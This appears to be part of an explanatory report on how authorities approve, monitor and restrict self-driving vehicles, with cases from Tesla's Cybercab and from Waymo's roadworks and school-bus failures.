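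California now requires several kinds of report:

| Record | Main contents | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash report | The crash, in the format the federal government uses | The DMV, as well as NHTSA |
| Immobilisation report | How long the car was stuck, attempts to move it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle | The DMV |
| Hard-braking report | Location, the object that triggered the braking, and speed lost | The DMV, for test vehicles only |
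| Police notice of a traffic violation | Time, place, alleged violation, and confirmation that the ADS was engaged | The company, which must forward it to the DMV |

Companies must file the crash reports with the state even if the federal government stops requiring them. On roads with a limit of 35 mph or higher, they must also report when a test vehicle brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by 3 m/s or more. These reports can reveal near misses that left no damage. For a traffic violation, the DMV may ask for video and for the car's speed, distances to other road users, and steering and braking commands. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the department depends on the company to forward it.

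### How do the data show who was driving?

Investigators need to know whether the ADS was engaged, and whether each steering or braking command came from the software, a person in the car or a remote driver. Every log entry needs an accurate time. The NTSB's reconstruction of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe depended on such detail, because less than a fifth of a second separated the software's braking from the operator's steering.

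The system's status at the moment of impact can mislead on its own. According to the California Assembly, a Pony.ai test vehicle crashed in California in October 2021 within 2.5 seconds of its ADS shutting down. Small rounding differences had triggered a false mismatch in the software's location data. The ADS was off at impact, but the shutdown had left less time than people needed on average in the takeover experiments. A fair record therefore has to include the seconds before the handover, any warning the system gave, and the person's first response.

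## Who grants permission to drive, and how is it cut back?

A driverless car may need permission from several authorities. One checks the vehicle's design, another decides whether it may drive itself on public roads, and a third may license the company that runs it. European and British authorities examine a vehicle before the public uses it. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, the federal government investigates afterwards, and states such as California decide whether driverless cars may use their roads.

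### What must a company show, and to whom?

| Route | What the company must show | To whom | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | An audited safety management system, credible tests and a safety case | A national approval authority | National law decides |
| EU type approval | That the automated driving system (ADS) poses no unreasonable risk in its approved use | A member state's approval authority | National law decides |
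| British authorisation | That the car can drive itself safely and legally | The Secretary of State for Transport | The authorised company |
| US federal rules | That the vehicle meets federal safety standards, which the maker certifies itself | Nobody in advance, but the regulator may investigate | State law decides |
| California permits | Test mileage at each stage and a safety case | The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | The manufacturer receives notices of traffic violations |

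A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a broad claim, such as "this car is safe enough for motorways", into narrower claims that evidence can support. For roadworks, the narrower claims might be that:

- the car detects a closed lane;
- it plans a path that stays out of the lane;
- it stops if it enters the lane by mistake;
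- the company learns of any failure and corrects it.

Track tests can show that a car detects cones and steers around them. These tests are weaker evidence that the car stops after a mistake, because a car that missed the cones may have no other sign that anything is wrong. An assessor therefore has to check whether several claims depend on the same sensors or software.

### Is UN Regulation 185 in force?

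On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules approved two parallel texts on automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a separate agreement, which includes the United States. Its members write agreed rules into their own law but do not have to recognise foreign approvals.

The rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a product's life. Manufacturers must also prove that their test tools are credible, monitor their vehicles after deployment and fit a data recorder, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

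Regulation 185 is still legally a draft and is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of it on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object by 30 January 2027. If adopted, it takes effect on the date of adoption, except in countries that have objected or have said they will not apply it from that date. The official notice shows that UN News was wrong to expect it to enter into force about a month after the June vote.

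Countries are already preparing to apply the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document dated 13 November and a series of workshops that began on 15 October. It lists no objections, but governments would send those to the UN Secretary-General rather than to the forum.

The preparations have also exposed gaps. A British paper from September identifies requirements with no matching instruction for assessors, and the reverse. A Japanese paper raises the question of how the rules should treat end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to reconstruct after a crash. Another British paper discusses approving an ADS separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with tyres and lights. A supplier would then not need a new assessment for each car model, but according to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper also lists unclear legal responsibility and companies withholding information from each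 other as risks.

### What does EU approval allow?

The European Commission's 2022 regulation, in its original form, covers three uses of fully automated vehicles: driving within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two points, and parking themselves in a predefined car park. If such a vehicle has a driver's seat, it may switch between human and automated driving only when stationary. Level 3 cars fall under UN Regulation 157 instead.

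The manufacturer has to document that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk, and the approval authority or an organisation working for it assesses that evidence. Under the regulation, risk is unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a human-driven vehicle in a comparable service. Because the test is overall risk, a car that is much safer than a human-driven one in daylight and somewhat less safe at dusk could still meet it.

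Even after the EU approves a vehicle, member states keep the right to regulate where fully automated vehicles may drive and how local transport services use them. A company could therefore have an approved vehicle and still not be allowed to run a taxi service with it in any European city.

### Who is responsible in Britain?

British law separates approval of the vehicle from permission for it to drive itself. According to the explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), the vehicle first needs type approval, a technical assessment. The Secretary of State for Transport then applies the "self-driving test". To pass, the vehicle must have a feature designed to drive it without human control or monitoring, and that feature must be able to do so safely and legally. If the vehicle passes, legal responsibility for the driving moves away from the person inside it.

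The Act divides responsibility among three parties:

| Party | Main responsibilities | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer | The way the car drives itself | The car runs a red light |
| User-in-charge, a person on board who can operate the controls | Insurance, roadworthiness, loads, children's seat belts, parking and tolls | The car has bald tyres |
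| Licensed operator, for journeys with no user-in-charge | Oversight, maintenance, insurance and general safety of the service | A taxi goes out with worn brakes |

The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offences arising from how the car drives itself. They must still be awake, fit and qualified to drive, and in the driving seat, because the car may issue a transition demand. They become the driver again when they take over. They may not use a mobile phone while the car drives, which partly closes the gap that UN Regulation 157 leaves for handheld devices.

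If the car breaks a traffic rule, the authorised company may face civil penalties, orders to fix the problem or provide redress, and suspension of its authorisation. The Act makes it a crime to withhold or misrepresent some safety information, because the regulator relies heavily on what companies report. In Britain, an omission like the one in Cruise's crash reports could lead to prosecution. Separate inspectors will investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame.

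The division of responsibility is clear when the ADS alone makes a mistake, but less clear when a remote worker contributes to it. Suppose an operator's remote assistant wrongly tells a car that a school bus has its signals off, as happened in Austin, and the car drives past. The authorised company is responsible for the driving, but the operator may have hired and trained the assistant. Regulators may have to decide whether the car should have relied on the assistant's answer, as well as whether the assistant should have given it.

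The British government cannot authorise any self-driving vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect. The Department for Transport published a draft for consultation in June 2026.

### How careful and competent must the car be?

The Act requires the principles to aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. In its *Statement of Safety Principles Consultation*, the Department for Transport (2026) proposes that level. It argues that this standard is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

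Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence considered the "careful and competent" standard too low for machines with better sensors and faster reactions. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard that anyone could measure, and that exceeding the international standard would delay deployment and any resulting reduction in deaths. But nobody has defined "careful and competent" precisely either, which weakens the argument about measurement. The argument about delay is stronger, but only if the cars turn out to be safer than the drivers they replace.

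The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions. British trials will be too small for some time to show whether cars meet one, and crash statistics become available only after the decision to authorise. Assessors will instead judge a car's behaviour against ten draft principles, which include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards, interacting safely with emergency services and staying within the car's design limits. The car should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group, so a benefit to passengers could not justify more injuries to cyclists.

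Driving tests for people offer a model for assessing self-driving vehicles. Britain's driving-test agency and vehicle approval authority have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, initially for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing cars that keep their lane automatically with a driver skilled enough to begin training as an examiner.

A test of behaviour can also catch breaches that cause no crash, such as driving into roadworks, which the first draft principle specifically mentions. But an examiner sees only a small sample of driving. A car that fails at one closure in 500 would probably pass a test that included ten, since it would get through all ten about 98% of the time:

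(1 − 1/500)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98

British authorities will therefore need to monitor cars after authorising them. The Act requires the Secretary of State to report every year on how the cars perform.

### Self-certification and California's staged permits

US carmakers do not need a regulator's approval before they sell a vehicle. They certify that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate later, according to Electrek. These standards cover features such as brakes, mirrors and crash protection. Insurance Journal reported in May 2025 that the country had no national regulations on self-driving technology itself.

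NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency is collecting comments until July 2027 on topics including roadworks, safety cases and remote assistance. Guidance can encourage companies to use the same methods, but ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

California requires a manufacturer to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy its cars commercially. Under the rules the California DMV adopted in April 2026, each test phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case covering the hardware, software and operations.

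The required 50,000 miles can reveal frequent faults but are far too few to measure rare ones. A fleet would need to drive 5,000 times as far without a death to show that its fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. The decision to grant a permit therefore has to depend mainly on the safety case.

The 2026 rules also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or driving in certain weather. When the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, it ended the company's whole service. It can now respond to a problem on one kind of road without stopping all of a company's driving.

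### May a car have no steering wheel?

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Fortune (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation the next day. The inquiry covers about 1,000 vehicles, according to WardsAuto.

Tesla had certified that the car meets every applicable federal standard. The dispute is over which standards apply, because many assume that a human driver sits behind a wheel and can reach a brake pedal. NHTSA wants to know whether Tesla decided for itself that some do not apply to an automated vehicle.

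There are sensible engineering reasons to leave out the controls. A pedal is of little use when nobody on board is supposed to drive, and a passenger who grabbed the wheel could cause a crash. But the standards still serve a purpose without a driver. A car with no brake pedal still has to stop within a safe distance, and somebody has to specify how to test that. If manufacturers decide for themselves which rules are irrelevant, they could drop useful requirements along with outdated ones.

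Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that the federal government and Tesla broadly share the aim of removing barriers to automated vehicles, but may disagree about how fast Tesla should be allowed to proceed. The government proposed in June 2026 to drop the requirement for manual controls in vehicles built to drive themselves, but it had not finalised the change when the Cybercab launched, according to Gear Live (2026).

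Amazon's Zoox had earlier certified that its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel, met the federal standards, and NHTSA investigated that too. In August 2025, the agency closed the investigation and granted Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides. Zoox agreed to remove or cover its statements that the vehicles met those standards.

A manufacturer that certifies its car claims that the car complies with the rules. With an exemption, the government allows the use of a car that does not meet certain rules, usually with conditions. An exemption takes longer, but the government, not the manufacturer, decides whether a missing control matters.

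In June 2026, the UN forum amended about 90 existing vehicle regulations to clarify how they apply to automated vehicles, including those without driver controls. British ministers also have the power to change approval rules for vehicles with no driver's seat.

Because the Cybercab has no driving controls, a police officer cannot take over a stranded one and drive it out of an ambulance's way.

### How did Waymo lose permission to use California's freeways?

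Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its cars then repeatedly entered roadworks, and one year later California barred them from the state's freeways. The dates up to June come from Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass signs for closed ramps and enter roadworks |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the incidents and restricts freeway driving until it has improved the response to closures |
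| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 driving systems |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software on the affected cars |
| 25 June | The cars begin to return to freeways |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
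| 6 November | A car tries to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| 11 November | The California DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides in all its markets |
| 17 November | The DMV makes its order public |

Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts Waymo's return to freeways in July. Waymo told NHTSA only that it "began to resume" freeway operations on 25 June, so both dates may be right.

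The first fix lasted less than a month before the incidents in May, and the second lasted a little over four months. In June, Waymo said it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving and notified state and federal regulators (Quartz, 2026). That is true of the spring restrictions, but they did not prevent the incidents in November.

According to Waymo's filing, the cars in the spring incidents may have failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Better cameras would not correct the priority problem, because a car might detect the cones and still drive between them to avoid a danger its software ranks higher. The June software was meant to improve recognition and priorities.

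The remedy also let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone, so Waymo did not rely on the new software to keep every car out. Another change improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, so it would not help if police slow traffic on an open stretch of road.

### Was the freeway order justified?

The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the encounters on US Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company also said it was working with the state to resume freeway driving and had paused it elsewhere to evaluate its performance.

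The lack of injuries is weak evidence that the cars were safe around roadworks, because whether a car entering a work zone hurts anyone depends partly on where the crew is standing. Road workers may have only cones for protection, and a car at 100 km/h covers 28 m every second. Waymo's published crash comparison predates its public freeway rides, so it does not resolve the concern either.

The department's order banned Waymo from freeways but let it continue on city streets, where its safety record is strongest. This fits the evidence better than suspending the whole fleet would have. The best argument against the order is that it moves trips onto streets with more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, and makes them longer, which exposes passengers to more traffic.

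Outside experts broadly supported the state. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University called the ban "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" and said that losing freeway access would hurt Waymo's airport business, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said the data still show that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, but that the vehicles often fail to understand context.

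The order has no end date. CBS News reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV will then decide whether the cars may return.

### Why did the cars drive past school buses?

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for such buses and then drive on too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation:

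1. The car stops or slows down for the bus.
2. Its software predicts what the bus and other vehicles intend to do.
3. It wrongly concludes that the car is blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. A feature designed to keep priority vehicles moving tells the car to get out of the way.
5. The car drives on while the bus's stop arm is still out or its lights are flashing.

The cars already had the feature for priority vehicles when a software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. The problem appeared after that release. Each function may have worked as intended in ordinary traffic, but together they produced an illegal manoeuvre.

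Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring: on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. In October, NHTSA began an investigation after a car in Atlanta, Georgia, stopped, steered around the front of a bus and passed its extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Investigation* notes that pupils were getting off on the other side of the bus.

Waymo decided on 30 October to issue an urgent software update and had installed it on every affected car by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. The company counted 12 police citations linked to the defect and no collisions.

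On 5 December, Waymo announced a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, more than two weeks after the updated software was in place. Waymo said it believed the fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The Austin school district disagreed. It had recorded a car passing a bus just after a pupil had crossed in front of the car and while the pupil was still in the road. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district said the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

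### Did the recall work?

The violations continued into 2026. One was the Austin incident of 12 January, which followed a remote assistant's wrong answer. The NTSB lists another two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy on every affected car. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

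The remedy may have worked as Waymo described without stopping all violations. It prevented cars from putting clearing the way ahead of waiting for the bus, but it could not correct a wrong answer from a remote assistant, a separate fault with the same result. A recall addresses a defect the company has identified, while a school district cares whether cars stop for its buses, whatever the cause.

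Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a count of violations would be more conclusive, because police issue a citation only if someone records the violation and they act on it. The period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

When deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also considered how often human drivers pass buses illegally. The comparison is partly fair, since five other vehicles passed the same bus in the January incident. But Waymo can correct its whole fleet with one update, while police have to deal with human drivers one at a time. A fault that persists across the fleet after an update therefore deserves more attention than the same number of unrelated human mistakes.

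### Why did the correction come from outside the car?

In both cases, the cars broke a rule without registering the violation. Some drove into roadworks as if the lane were open. Others stopped for a bus, so they had detected it, but then drove past as if that were correct. Nothing on board therefore prompted a takeover.

Other people and systems had to detect these incidents. Waymo's staff found the first school-bus case by reviewing fleet data, and the company restricted its own cars twice in the spring. Police issued citations, and a video of the Highway Patrol incident spread on social media. The school district collected its own evidence, and the Austin bus in the January incident had cameras that recorded vehicles passing its stop arms.

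Roadworks rarely have an equivalent record. Crew members may see a driverless car enter a closure, but they are busy and may not know whom to tell. The authorities could therefore know much more about a fleet's behaviour near school buses than near roadworks, even if the cars fail equally often at both. California's new notices to companies help only when a police officer sees or learns of the violation.

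Crash precursors could give earlier warning of some problems. The European Commission presented research on such measures to the UN working group in October 2026, using data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But this measure would not detect a car driving alone in a closed lane, because there is no vehicle ahead of it, so authorities also need records of rule violations.

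### Recalls, restrictions and new software

Authorities and companies can cut back a car's permission in several ways:

| Action | Who takes it | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | The company | Where or when the cars drive | Waymo leaves freeways in May 2026 |
| Safety recall | The company, under NHTSA's oversight | Usually the software | Waymo's school-bus recall in 2025 |
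| Recall query | NHTSA | Nothing at first; it may lead to a further remedy | The school-bus inquiry of November 2026 |
| Permit restriction | The California DMV | The conditions in which the cars may drive | The freeway order of November 2026 |
| Suspension | The California DMV | All driving that the permit allowed | Cruise in October 2023 |

Recalling a driverless fleet does not usually require taking cars to a garage. Waymo owns its vehicles and updates their software itself, so there are no private owners who might ignore the notice. The recall still creates a public record of the defect and gives NHTSA a stated remedy to check. Once a manufacturer reports a safety defect, US law also prohibits it from selling the affected vehicles or putting them on the market until they are fixed, as NHTSA reminded Waymo in connection with another recall. This restriction matters more to a company with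 unsold cars than to one that operates its own fleet.

A state can restrict a permit before anyone understands what caused a failure. If a fleet's cars keep entering roadworks on freeways, the state can bar the fleet from freeways the same day, while engineers may need weeks to find and test a correction. However, the restriction does not change the software, so the cars could still enter roadworks on city streets.

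Every software update raises the question of whether an earlier approval should still count. The August 2025 release introduced the school-bus problem into a fleet that was already carrying passengers. If an authority had been required to approve each release, it might have caught the error, but the urgent correction in November would have needed approval too. In October 2026, Dutch officials proposed to a UN group that authorities supervise a company's process for developing and changing AI, so that each model update would not need a new approval. A compromise would let companies install urgent restrictions immediately but require outside checks before they release changes to how cars predict or rank other road users' actions.

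### How could Waymo prove that its cars are ready to return?

The DMV has not said publicly how many roadworks the cars must pass without a mistake. A simple calculation gives an idea of the scale. Suppose the state wanted 95% confidence that a car enters a closure by mistake less than once in every 1,000 encounters. If the chance of a mistake is p, the chance of n encounters in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

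n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000 encounters

If the test cars met 50 closures a night, 3,000 encounters would take two months. One mistake would raise the requirement to about 4,700 encounters, and a major change to the software might mean starting again. The encounters would also have to vary, because passing the same row of cones 3,000 times is little evidence that the cars can handle a closed ramp or a police traffic break.

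The state's order still allows freeway testing with a person behind the wheel, and Waymo says it is continuing such tests. The test driver protects road crews, but if the driver takes over as soon as the cones appear, nobody learns whether the car would have stayed out of the closed lane. Simulation can continue the drive after the takeover, though the result depends on how realistically it reproduces the scene. On a closed track, the driver can wait longer without endangering anyone. But engineers have to choose the track layouts, and the failures on public roads involved closures that their earlier tests had not prepared the cars to handle.
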